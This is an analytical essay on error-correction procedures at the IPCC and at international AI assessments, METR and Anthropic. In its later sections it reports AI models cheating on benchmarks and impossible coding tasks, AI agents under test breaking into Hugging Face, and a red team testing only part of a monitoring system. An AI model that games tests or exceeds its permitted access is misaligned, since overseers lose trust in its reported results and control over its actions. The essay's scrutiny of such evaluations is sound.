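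Under the current version of the procedure, the IPCC (2013) accepts only claims about errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided at the time. Claimants cannot use it to introduce research that appeared after the literature cut-off date (the deadline for work to be considered in a report), express a different opinion or reinterpret the evidence. A source not cited in the report is admissible only if it bears directly on an error of fact.

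These rules still leave room for argument. They cover mistakes of sourcing, interpretation and analysis only when the mistakes arise from an error of fact or accuracy. If authors call a claim "very likely" based on one weak source, they could treat a critic's charge of inaccuracy as a difference of opinion.

The co-chairs and the Bureau members for that working group then decide whether to act. They can close the case only if they all agree that it needs no action, so one official who takes the claim seriously can keep it open. This is a useful protection for people outside the IPCC, but this stage has no time limit, so a case could stay there for months.

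If the case continues, the co-chairs ask the coordinating lead authors, the scientists who led the chapter, whether they agree there is an error. If those scientists are no longer available, the co-chairs choose the best-qualified replacements they can find.

### When the authors agree

If the error is typographical and the authors agree, the working group's support staff write and post the erratum under the co-chairs' supervision. For a more serious error, the co-chairs and authors first decide whether the chapter team knows enough to write the correction. If it does, the coordinating lead authors draft an erratum and the working group's Bureau approves it. Neither route has a deadline.

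If the team needs help, the co-chairs and Bureau appoint a review team with at least two outside experts and at least one of the chapter's authors. The review team has two months to propose an erratum. If the Bureau, the authors and the review team can't agree on the wording, the IPCC chair has another two months to appoint an independent review committee. The committee must have at least three experts, none of whom wrote the chapter or served as an author or Bureau member on that assessment or the current one. It proposes a revised erratum, with no deadline.

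### When the authors disagree

If the authors deny the error, they write a short defence of the text. Within two months the co-chairs appoint an initial review group of two Bureau members and at least one author from the current assessment, or an outside expert if no such author is available. The group has two months to report. If it agrees with the authors, the authors have two more months to explain in writing why the text was correct. The Bureau approves the explanation, the Secretariat informs the claimant, and the case is closed.

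If the group finds an error, the Bureau tries to agree with the authors on an erratum. If they cannot agree, the IPCC chair appoints an independent review committee within two months, under the same rules on who can serve. The committee then has two months to propose what to do. It cannot issue a correction itself. If it finds an error, the authors still have to accept the finding and write the erratum, and the Bureau has to approve it.

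If they still can't agree, the IPCC chair and the co-chairs write a "Contested Erratum", which the chair signs and the IPCC posts with its other errata. The notice describes the alleged error and explains that the issue cannot be settled until the IPCC reassesses the subject in the current or next round of reports. This prevents authors from keeping an alleged error out of public view by refusing to cooperate. However, the rules do not require the notice to give the independent committee's conclusion. A reader might see only that "issues have been raised", even if three independent experts had found that the sentence was false.

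The IPCC's public fact sheet is a little misleading because it leaves out a step. In it, the IPCC writes that the chair appoints an independent committee if officials can't agree whether to act. Under the protocol, the officials go to the authors next, and the committee is appointed only after further disagreement.

### Errors in the summaries

Governments also take part in correcting a summary for policymakers, since they approved it. The IPCC must first address any error in the underlying chapter. The co-chairs who wrote the summary and the relevant chapter authors then draft an erratum for the summary, which the working group's Bureau and then the Panel must approve. The Panel can delegate its approval to the Executive Committee, but the committee may defer the decision to the next session. The procedure for the Synthesis Report is similar, with the whole IPCC Bureau in place of the working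 group's.

The summary, the most widely read text, is therefore the slowest to correct. If authors disputed an error in a chapter and then again in the summary, the time limits alone could add up to 16 months. That is unlikely, because authors who had accepted the chapter correction would have little reason to resist the one in the summary. But even an undisputed error in a summary might have to wait for a meeting of governments. The IPCC could reduce the harm by telling readers at once that a chapter correction affects the summary, but the rules don't require it to.

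### How the draft changed

The October 2010 draft was three pages long and much simpler than the final version. It allowed only a co-chair of the report, a coordinating lead author of the chapter or a current Bureau member to start the process. Anyone can do so under the final version, which is a clear improvement.

Although the IPCC made it easier to open a case, other changes made it harder to close one against the authors' wishes. Under the draft, an independent committee that found an error would write the erratum itself, and the working group's Bureau, the co-chairs and the IPCC chair would then approve it without a vote from the authors. Under the final rules, the authors write the correction and can refuse to do so.

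The likely reason is the principle, added in the final text, that corrections should rest on consensus as far as possible, as the reports do. Consensus makes sense for a report that weighs thousands of studies, because disagreement among authors often means the evidence is unclear, but it makes less sense for a factual error. For example, a reader could establish that the two glacier sentences contradicted each other without needing the authors' consent.

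In the May 2011 version, the IPCC kept the draft's time limits, so a disputed error would have taken about three months to process. The IPCC increased this to eight months when it amended the procedure in October 2013.

| Stage when the authors dispute the error | Draft, October 2010 | Adopted, May 2011 | Amended, October 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint the initial review group | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 months |
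| Group reports | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Appoint the independent committee | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months |
| Committee proposes an erratum or other action | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months |
| Total | About 3 months | About 3 months | 8 months |

These totals exclude the steps without a deadline, such as the first decision to act, the negotiations with the authors and the Bureau's approval.

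The IPCC (2013) openly explained the longer limits in a report to the Panel, describing the old ones as "very difficult to meet" because people were hard to reach, conference calls were hard to arrange, and few experts would agree to serve on review groups. Its Executive Committee did not want to keep missing deadlines and asked for realistic ones. The Panel agreed, and the IPCC (2013) set every limit at two months.

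This is a fair reason for some extension, since volunteers have other jobs and a rule has little effect if everyone breaks it. But the IPCC extended the limits further than it first intended. In September 2012, the Executive Committee wanted to revise them "under special circumstances", according to the minutes (IPCC, 2012). A year later it proposed a single limit for all cases, which made the two-week steps about four times longer and the one-month steps twice as long. The IPCC could have kept the short limits for ordinary cases and, when it couldn't find reviewers, allowed an extension and published the reason.

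The IPCC also dropped a draft requirement to explain publicly why it had rejected a claim. The draft gave the authors two weeks to write an explanation for the IPCC's website if reviewers found no error. The authors still write one under the final rules, but the Secretariat only has to inform the claimant. The protocol doesn't include a reason for the change. Officials may have worried that publishing every rejected claim would publicize baseless ones.

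Some of the IPCC's leaders wanted more openness. At the January 2013 meeting, Chris Field, co-chair of Working Group II, proposed a web page with the full record of how the IPCC had handled each claim. Thomas Stocker, co-chair of Working Group I, suggested that the closing message to each claimant include the scientific reasoning. According to the IPCC, Pachauri concluded that the response should depend on the claim. That gave officials flexibility, but people outside the IPCC could not count on a reasoned answer.

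### The 2035 claim under the protocol

If Cogley had emailed the Secretariat on 1 December 2009 under the present rules, his claim would have passed the test, because the authors could have discovered the error by checking their own citation and comparing their two sentences. He could also have used Kotlyakov's 1996 paper, which the chapter did not cite, because it bore directly on an error of fact. Raina's government paper of November 2009 would have failed because it appeared after the cut-off date and offered a different view of why glaciers retreat. The test would have separated the good objection from the bad one, which Pachauri did not do at the time.

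If the authors had agreed, someone would first have had to classify the error. If the IPCC had accepted the press's theory of swapped digits and treated the date as typographical, its staff could have posted 2350, another unsupported date, without the Bureau's approval. Handled properly, the error would have gone to the chapter team, who would have had to decide whether they knew enough about glaciers to fix it. They probably didn't, because, as RealClimate pointed out, the leading glacier experts had worked on Working Group I's volume instead. A review team including two glaciologists would then have had two months, so an erratum would have appeared in early February 2010 at the earliest.

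If the authors had resisted, as Murari Lal was still doing in January 2010, an initial review group would have been in place by 1 February and reported by 1 April. If the authors had rejected its finding, an independent committee would have followed by 1 June and proposed a remedy by 1 August. Under the 2011 limits, this would have taken until about 1 March. If the authors had still refused, the IPCC would have posted a Contested Erratum and left the matter to its next report, which came out in 2014.

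In practice, authors would rarely hold out that long against a panel of glaciologists. But the example shows that the procedure would not necessarily have been faster than what happened. The IPCC published its statement on 20 January 2010, probably before either route would have finished. The procedure's advantage is that it ends with a corrected sentence that experts have checked, whereas the January 2010 statement made no correction.

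The IPCC would also have had no duty to tell the public anything while the case was open. Its tracking system is on a protected website, and it publishes errata only at the end, when even a short explanation is optional. According to IOL, when the Panel adopted the protocol, Pachauri said he expected to fix errors "within a week or so", sometimes within a day or two, and that the IPCC would promptly announce that it was looking into possible flaws. The protocol contains neither the one-week limit nor the early notice, though officials can still choose to issue a holding statement.

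### The record of use

By September 2013 the IPCC had applied the protocol 26 times, slightly less than once a month. The Executive Committee judged that it was "working very well" and that officials had communicated with claimants in good time in every case. But the IPCC did not report how many of the 26 claims led to an erratum or how long each took, so outsiders cannot check that judgment.

According to the minutes, Field reported in September 2012 that officials had finished handling a claim about disaster trends in the 2007 report, and that the deadlines had been hard to meet. The minutes do not record what the officials decided. At the same meeting, the Executive Committee ordered an audit of the tracking system to make sure that it was up to date and held all the relevant documents, so apparently even insiders couldn't yet rely on it for a full account.

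At least one case, about the 2007 volume on reducing emissions, reached an independent committee. In January 2013 the committee's members still needed to consult further with the authors. The IPCC last updated that volume's errata on 4 November 2013, though the disputed claim may not have been the reason.

In one ordinary case, a critic named Tony Thomas wrote to the IPCC on 8 February 2012 about an error in its 1995 report. HotWhopper's *WUWT arrives late to IPCC party* (2013) quotes an IPCC spokesman as saying that the panel had acknowledged the letter and sent it to the working group concerned. The errata for the 1995 report are dated 9 March 2012 and, according to HotWhopper, contain only that one error. If Thomas's letter prompted this erratum, the IPCC took 30 days to correct a report that was about 17 years old. That is a good result, though longer than Pachauri's week. Yet the erratum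 evidently did not settle the matter even for Thomas, because in August 2013 the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That published his complaint that the IPCC had still not corrected the error.

The IPCC also applies the protocol to old reports. In January 2023, it issued an erratum for its 2005 report on carbon dioxide capture and storage. Correcting such reports is worthwhile because governments and engineers may still use them.

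For the sixth assessment, the IPCC lists a main errata document for each of the three working group volumes and three special reports. The documents for the volumes date from July, November and December 2022. It also lists separate corrections to 11 figures, seven of them in Working Group II's volume, and errata for 11 translated summaries. One document can list many corrections, so these numbers don't show how many individual mistakes were corrected. They also don't measure how accurate the reports are, since a body that looks harder for errors will publish more errata.

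The page does not show when anyone first reported an error, so readers can't calculate response times from it. Some entries give only the date of the latest update, which leaves unclear when each correction first appeared. The errata for the 2014 volume on reducing emissions, for example, are listed only as "updated" in March 2021.

The IPCC has tried to make its corrections easier to find within the reports. In 2013 its Executive Committee proposed keeping one unaltered electronic version of each report, clearly marked as the official record, and offering a second "working version" with flags that link to the corrections. Readers could then see both the original text and its errors. But the IPCC planned to start with the fifth assessment and two recent special reports, so the 2007 glacier chapter, which most needed the flags, was not included.

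### The 2026 review

The IPCC is supposed to review its principles every five years. The pandemic delayed the review planned for 2020, and the Panel returned to the subject in Bangkok in March 2026. The Bureau had chosen 12 topics for the Panel, including artificial intelligence and conflicts of interest, but not the error protocol.

According to the IPCC (2026), Germany had complained about the procedure, saying that errors were not published consistently across reports and that the rapid response process lacked transparency. It wanted officials to inform a government whenever they changed a correction that government had submitted. The layout of the errata page, at least, supports the first complaint, because corrected figures from Working Group II have their own files, while each of the other two volumes has a single document.

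The IPCC chair was concerned that only typographical errors qualify for the simple route, so a minor slip such as a wrongly described line on a graph has to go through the much more demanding one. He suggested replacing "typographical" with "editorial". This would save time on trivial corrections, but "editorial" is a vague word, and the Asia chapter's writers had used it to dismiss a request to remove their faulty glacier table. It would be safer to list the kinds of mistake that qualify and exclude any that alter a number, a date or a stated probability.

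### Fairness and speed

The IPCC has good reasons to hear from the authors before it corrects their text. They know their sources, and a critic's correction can also be wrong, as the date 2350 shows. The IPCC also has determined opponents, some of whom would gladly submit their disagreements as errors. A fixed test lets officials reject these without seeming to invent an excuse. And scientists, who write for the IPCC without pay, might be less willing to contribute if it changed their text without asking.

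This supports consulting the authors, but not giving them a veto. People are poor judges of their own mistakes, especially when admitting one may attract press coverage. The InterAcademy Council had advised the IPCC to consider, in its conflict-of-interest policy, how far authors and review editors would be assessing their own work. The protocol partly meets this concern because the independent committee excludes anyone involved in the disputed assessment. The draft met it better by letting that committee write the erratum.

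If the IPCC announced every claim of error as it arrived, anyone could generate a headline about an investigation by sending an email. That risk is much smaller once officials have reached a decision, so secrecy is harder to defend for closed cases. A public list of closed cases, with the date of each claim, the outcome and a short reason, would have let outsiders see whether the IPCC was rejecting sound claims or missing its deadlines. Field's proposal would have provided this list with little extra work, since officials already had to keep the records.

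The slowness matters more for bodies that publish more often. Eight months is roughly a tenth of an IPCC cycle, but two-thirds of the time between annual reports such as the UN AI panel's. An annual AI assessment body that copied these limits could still be disputing a sentence when its next report was nearly finished. But the Contested Erratum would work better for an annual body, which would have to return to a disputed claim within about a year. The IPCC may leave such a claim unresolved for years, until its next assessment.

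## How international AI assessments update and correct themselves

The two international AI assessments, the International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI, don't seem to have a public procedure for correcting errors. The IPCC has one, though it would be slow for a body that reports every year. Both AI assessments have promised to keep up with new evidence, but they have said much less about what they would do about a statement that was wrong when published.

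### The Safety Report's written rules

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the project's principles and procedures on 1 February 2024, before any edition had appeared. The Chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say over a report's scope, writers, content and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are mostly government nominees, meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. The Chair and the Secretariat, which provides administrative support, try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides, and members who still disagree can ask for a footnote or appendix recording their view.

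All of this happens before publication. The rules assign no one to examine errors that readers find later, set no deadline for replies and make no provision for errata.

The procedures may also have lapsed. They cover only the two versions of the first report, from May 2024 and January 2025, and were due for an update before any further reports. A second full report came out in 2026, but no revised rules seem to be public. In that report, Bengio and colleagues describe their process only as far as review and revision. Outside specialists read early drafts, then the advisory panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined draft, and the writers use the feedback "where appropriate".

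A reader who spots a mistake can email the Secretariat. In the January 2025 report, the UK government also asked people with questions about the content to contact the Scientific Lead, Sören Mindermann. The 2026 edition gives only the Secretariat's general address. At the IPCC, by contrast, staff have to log and acknowledge each claimed error.

The Safety Report has one advantage over the IPCC in that Bengio could correct a sentence on the day he learned it was wrong, without the consent of whoever wrote it. But he would then be both responsible for the report and the judge of whether it was wrong, and a critic whose claim he rejected could not appeal to anyone else.

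### Results that arrived after the writing stopped

The first full report was finished on 5 December 2024 and came out on 29 January 2025. In between, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a two-page Chair's note to the front of the report.

The note describes the results, charts them against those of earlier models, and discusses what they might mean for risks such as hacking and biological attacks. Bengio cautioned that no public information was available yet about how o3 performed on real-world work. He asked people to read the risk assessments "with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities since the report was written". He admitted that he and many other experts had until recently thought one of the reasoning tests was out of reach.

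This was a good solution. The text described the evidence as of 5 December, and rewriting it in January would have added new claims after the review had finished. Saying nothing would have left readers with an account that was already out of date when it was published. But Bengio did not identify which sentences o3 had made outdated, so readers had to work that out themselves.

The 2026 edition, published on 3 February, has no such note in its table of contents, although its latest evidence was again about two months old. A note would not have kept its two-hour figure for software tasks current, because METR did not add the model that exceeded it until 17 days after publication.

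### The Key Updates of 2025

The official announcement, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), explains that the field was "evolving too quickly for a single annual report". PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) repeats this six weeks later. Bengio and colleagues gave the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In January 2025 these models were new and their implications uncertain, but by October all the major general-purpose models were trained to reason this way.

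*International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025), published on 15 October, covers new capabilities and their implications for risks including biological weapons, hacking and job losses. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published on 25 November, covers technical safeguards and risk management.

Many of the same people wrote the Key Updates and the 2026 report, and the Expert Advisory Panel advised on both. The main difference was in outside review. The October update credited five people for comments, and the November update credited three. The full 2026 report listed about 70 informal reviewers, 30 civil society groups and 18 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

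The October update may have had slightly more review than this suggests. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025) names four Australian organisations as contributors, but the update lists none of them. The government's page for the 2026 report names the same four, and that report does list them as reviewers, so the government may have copied the names from one page to the other.

With only three named commenters, a mistake outside their specialities is more likely to get through. However, a few specialists can check a short document well, and a long list of reviewers didn't keep an error out of the IPCC's glacier chapter.

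Neither Key Update lists correcting earlier statements among its aims. The October update covers "selected risk areas where significant new evidence has emerged", and in November Bengio and colleagues set out to document what had changed since January. The October update adds a good deal of evidence but withdraws nothing. Perhaps the January report contained no error worth correcting, though that would be unusual for a document with more than 200 pages of text. Outsiders can't tell whether nobody found a mistake or somebody found one and the team didn't record it.

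The October writers did know of a probable error in a test they used. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields. The first reference in their update is an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. In an article published the same day as the update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported that the best systems' scores on the exam had risen from about 5% to 25% that year, but they didn't mention the faulty answers. A model that answers correctly loses the mark if the answer key is wrong, so the scores may have understated what the systems knew. The omission did not make the article false, but it gave readers less reason for caution than the update's references did.

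No Key Update seems to have followed the 2026 report. The Australian government still counted only two Key Updates when it last revised its page, on 1 June 2026. By 5 December, 305 days had passed since the report came out, longer than the wait in 2025 that led Bengio and his colleagues to introduce the updates.

### The UN panel's rules and reports

The UN panel started with even fewer rules. *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, a June 2025 UN draft of the founding resolution, provides for a session with the General Assembly up to twice a year, in addition to the annual report and thematic briefs. It requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but contains nothing on corrections. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles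 and adopted a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own rules.

The UN panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs are responsible for writing its rules. This could be an advantage, because they could adopt an error procedure themselves, whereas the IPCC had to take its procedure to a meeting of governments. But they would need staff to run it. In a United Nations transcript, a reporter pointed out to Secretary-General António Guterres that the resolution calls for staff support "within existing resources" and that the UN has none. Guterres replied that there would be many possibilities for finding the money.

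In its preliminary report of 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that the report "will be updated progressively throughout the year" and that any snapshot of the field "requires a commitment to revision". It is unclear whether the panel meant to change the text or only to publish briefs alongside it. If the text changes, people who quoted the July wording will need a dated list of the changes. The report also has an ISBN for a print edition, and printed copies cannot be updated.

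Correcting one sentence in the executive summary of a report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could mean changing eight files, because the panel offers the summary in six languages and the full report in English and French. The panel's next annual report is meant to inform a meeting of governments in May 2027, ten months after the preliminary report.

The July text already contains one small mistake. In the disclaimer, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where they presumably meant "unanimous". Few readers will be misled, but the sentence is meant to describe how far 40 experts agree, and a one-line erratum would correct the word.

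The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed with its first thematic brief on 21 September, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The brief covers the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. It was released as an "advance unedited version", a label UN bodies put on texts they issue before the UN's editors have finished with them. Governments could therefore read about a summer incident in September. Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so the faster release probably came with some loss of accuracy. In the press release, one member's quotation makes the same point twice in almost identical words, which also suggests haste.

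The label can also mislead people about what will change. Some readers may think the findings are provisional, while others may assume that the edited version will differ only in grammar and layout. If the panel made a silent edit, correcting a fact without listing the change, few people would notice because they expect an edited version to read differently. The panel could avoid this by publishing a short list of any substantive changes with the edited version.

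In its press release for the brief, the panel did not mention the Safety Report's February finding on loss of control, which the incident had called into question. Bengio helps lead both bodies and is well placed to say whether that finding still holds, but neither has a rule requiring anyone to do so.

### How the UN responded to critics in 2026

Public criticism of the panel in 2026 was mostly about its independence and its choice of emphasis. On 8 July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of its members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of improper influence.

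They also noted that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. A panel that takes its figures from a few sources will also repeat those sources' mistakes. Yet they did not include a corrections procedure among their five recommendations. The closest is a proposal to publish the panel's deliberations and its responses to expert feedback, which would at least let outsiders see whether the panel had ignored a warning.

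A week later, in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticised the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argued that this wording obscures the people who build the systems, compared with earlier definitions by the OECD and the EU. An erratum would be the wrong remedy, because a definition can be unhelpful without being false, but the panel could reconsider the wording in its next report. The panel does not seem to have replied publicly to either article.

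The criticism about money did get an answer. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 25 September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". According to Citizen Portal, a UN official had earlier promised safeguards against such conflicts. Ahmed's article appeared 79 days after Tucker and colleagues raised questions about donors and undeclared interests.

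This was not an admission of a factual error. A conflict of interest gives readers a reason to check a finding more carefully, but it doesn't make the finding false. The case is therefore little evidence of how the UN would handle a wrong number. Corrections can also address undeclared interests. Medical journals publish them when an author has failed to declare a financial interest, and the panel could do the same if it kept a public register of its members' interests.

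### Labels that mislead

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page for the first Safety Report has a notice that the publication "was withdrawn". Just below, the government explains that the report has moved to its own website. The page's list of changes has only two entries, for first publication and for added translations. "Moved" would have been a better word, because withdrawing a scientific paper usually means that something is seriously wrong with it, and anyone who sees only the first line, in a search result for example, could reasonably conclude that the authors had retracted the report.

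The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page dates the report 3 February 2025, exactly a year too early. A revision of the page on 1 June 2026 did not correct this. Someone relying on that date would think the evidence was a year older than it is.

A label of one or two sentences is enough to tell readers what kind of document they have. Two days after announcing the 2026 report, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report reissued *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) under the heading "update for completeness", with a note at the end that a link and a quotation had been added. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford white paper on how to set up the UN panel, states in a footnote that this version reflects a draft resolution of 19 March 2025. The United Nations warns that its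 transcript of the July launch was produced by speech-recognition software and is not an official record.

### Living systematic reviews in medicine

Medical researchers have a more developed way of keeping an assessment current. A systematic review gathers all the studies that meet set criteria on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. In a living systematic review, the reviewers keep searching for new studies and add them as they appear. The Australian physician Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed the idea in 2014. Cochrane, an international network that publishes reviews of medical evidence, later adopted it, typically with monthly searches.

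Cochrane distinguishes updates, which involve a new search for studies, from amendments, which cover any other change, including the correction of a mistake. New versions can have their own citation, older ones stay available, and a section called "What's new" lists the changes. A doctor who relied on last year's version can find it again and see whether the conclusion changed because of a new trial or an error in the earlier version. Cochrane updates its living reviews far more often than either AI body publishes, yet it still records corrections.

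The main drawback of a living review is the labour it requires. Researchers can move on from an ordinary review once it is published, but a living review needs people to search for and screen studies every month for as long as it stays open. Editors and peer reviewers have to return to it as well. For this reason, proponents recommend the format only for questions that matter to current decisions, where the evidence is still uncertain and new studies are likely. Some teams that started living reviews during the COVID-19 pandemic stopped updating them, leaving readers with out-of-date reviews.

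AI risk would meet all three conditions, but the method doesn't transfer easily. In medicine, a new trial of a drug adds to the older trials, which remain evidence about the same drug. A test of a new AI model often makes older models' results irrelevant to what the best systems can do, so the authors would have to reconsider their conclusions instead of adding a study to an average. Each update to the Safety Report would also require consulting advisers from over 30 countries.

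A mixed approach looks more practical. The bodies could continuously update a few tables of test results, with a changelog, and publish their judgements about risk only in dated reports.

### Whether frequent updates make errata unnecessary

A body that publishes often could correct some errors by putting the right figure in its next document instead of issuing an erratum. Most numbers in this field go out of date within months, so this would save time on sentences that few people still rely on. For example, a mistyped score for a model that nobody uses any more hardly needs its own notice.

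But the two AI bodies don't publish often enough.

| Publication | Date | Time since that body's previous publication |
|---|---|---|
| First full Safety Report | 29 January 2025 | |
| October Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 259 days |
| November Key Update | 25 November 2025 | 41 days |
| Second full Safety Report | 3 February 2026 | 70 days |
| UN panel's preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | |
| UN panel's first thematic brief | 21 September 2026 | 82 days |
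| UN panel's next annual report | Planned for May 2027 | About eight months |

Critics rightly called the IPCC slow for taking 68 days to respond after *Science* reported doubts about its glacier date, but only one of the gaps in the table is shorter.

The next publication may also cover different topics, because it focuses on areas with new evidence and an old mistake may be in an area with none. If the January 2025 report had contained a wrong figure on copyright, neither Key Update would have been a natural place to correct it. The next full report would not have helped either, because Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope and dropped copyright, privacy, bias and environmental effects.

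Even when an update gives the right new number, a wrong old one can still do harm, because people use the two together to measure progress. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported that the length of software task that the best AI systems could complete half the time rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August. If growth is steady, the doubling time *T* is

$$T = \frac{\Delta t \times \ln 2}{\ln(h_2/h_1)}$$

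where *Δt* is the time between the two measurements, and *h₁* and *h₂* are the earlier and later task lengths. Going from 40 minutes to two hours in seven months gives a doubling time of about 4.4 months. Suppose that the January figure had been wrong and should have been 60 minutes. The doubling time would then be seven months, and a forecast for a year after August would fall from about 13 hours to under seven. A reader who had only the correct August figure would have no way to notice the problem.

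Each new document can also introduce new mistakes. The Key Update of October 2025 reported that AI found 77% of the "synthetic" software vulnerabilities in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the executive summary of the 2026 report, published four months later, this became 77% of "the vulnerabilities present in real software". Both descriptions may be defensible if the organisers planted the flaws in real programs. But most officials would take the later wording to mean flaws that had arisen naturally, which is a more alarming result. The summary is the part of the report that most people read, and its wording is less accurate than that of the shorter Key Update.

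Frequent updates probably increase the need for errata, particularly if they go through less review. Publishing the corrections in the updates themselves would keep the extra work small. Every Key Update and thematic brief could include a short list of corrections to the body's earlier publications, with the old wording, the new wording and the date someone reported the problem. If there were no corrections, the authors could write "none", so that readers would know they had at least considered the question. Serious errors would still need their own notice immediately, because the next update might be eight months away.

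## Corrections published by AI evaluators and developers since 2025

AI developers and evaluators have published many more corrections than the two international assessment bodies have. Anthropic opens several of its system cards with a changelog, METR keeps one on its results page, and other groups have edited or withdrawn claims about AI since 2025. Most of these corrections changed a number or a label, but one changed a rating of catastrophic risk.

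The notices rarely give the name of the person who found an error or the date they reported it, so outsiders can't calculate most response times. They can measure only the time from publication to correction, which is the longest the response could have taken. If a correction comes three months after publication, somebody may have reported the error on the first day or the last.

### METR's penalty term

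To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR typically runs the model eight times on each task and fits a curve to the results. Until 3 March 2026, its code chose the curve by maximising

$$C \sum_t w_t \left[ S_t \log p_t + (1 - S_t)\log(1 - p_t) \right] - \beta^2$$

*S* is the share of attempts the model passed on task *t*, *p* is the success rate the curve predicts, and *w* is a weight that keeps large families of similar tasks from dominating. The sum measures how well the curve fits the results. The last term was the mistaken penalty on steep curves (those with a large *β*). *C*, which METR had set to 10, controls how much the fit counts relative to that penalty.

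The penalty, a common way to stop a curve from fitting noise, flattened the curves, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models. In a simplified example, a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, and a curve through that point crosses 50% at about 10 hours if *β* is 0.6 and at 16 hours if *β* is 0.5. For a weak model that passes only 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change lowers the 50% horizon from about 6 minutes to just under 4. The real effect was much smaller, at most about 20% for recent models.

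METR fixed the problem by raising *C* to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it too small to matter. METR describes the mistake openly in its post about the fix but does not say who found it or when.

The Safety Report's figures imply that time horizons double about every four and a half months. At that rate, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of growth. This is small compared with the wide confidence intervals, and METR did not withdraw any conclusion because of the cut.

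METR checked its other modelling choices too, because one clear mistake might mean there were others. In one test, it changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's few real failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve, much as the penalty did.

The human times are also unreliable. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When nobody completed a task under timed conditions, staff guessed its length, and 80% of those guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than labeled. One method of removing this noise lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone, though METR warns against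 relying on these numbers.

METR had reasons for these other choices and a competent critic could defend them, so they were not errors of fact. Even the penalty was close to a reasonable choice. When METR tested its curves on tasks left out of the fitting, the most accurate version forced all models to share one slope. That result would have given some support to a penalty that pulled each model's slope towards the average, but METR had no good reason to pull them towards zero.

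### Anthropic's changelogs

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, contained wrong figures for "Claude Code Impossible Tasks", a test of whether a model cheats on coding problems that it can't solve honestly. Anthropic published the correct figures on 5 August in an addendum about its next model, Opus 4.1, but did not correct the original card until 2 September. During those four weeks, people who read only the original card had no sign of the error. Anthropic did disclose in the changelog that the correct figures had first appeared elsewhere.

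Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 on four dates between 6 February and 6 March 2026. Several of the changes came from better detection of cheating. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, the company found three more cases in which the model had cheated, and lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it lowered the best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73% and the multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

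Anthropic used different methods to correct its two BrowseComp scores. For the single agent, it marked three tainted answers as wrong. For the multi-agent system, it found 11 tainted answers, blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, and the system still got eight right. Rerunning the problems is fairer, because a model that found an answer improperly might have been able to work it out anyway. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so other scores in the same chart may still count tainted answers as correct.

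These entries are easy to use because they give the old and new figures and the reason for the change. Anthropic was equally precise in correcting its account of a past promise. The card had said that the company promised to write sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", the wording in the Opus 4.5 card. The new wording is narrower, but anyone can check it against that card.

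Other changelog entries give much less detail. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day. It removed a quotation wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview, which came from Opus 4.6. It also corrected the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, because the card did not match the latest version of the group's report. The changelog includes neither the deleted quotation nor the old findings, so anyone who had already quoted the card would need a saved copy to check whether their quotation was the one removed.

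Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model, Anthropic revised its description of how it had tested its monitoring system. The revision was meant to "clarify" that the red team, staff who try to defeat a safeguard, had tested one key component and not the full system. This matters more than a wrong benchmark score because a safety argument is weaker if nobody has attacked most of the safeguard. The word "clarify" makes the change sound stylistic, but readers of the first version could have believed that the whole system had passed a test.

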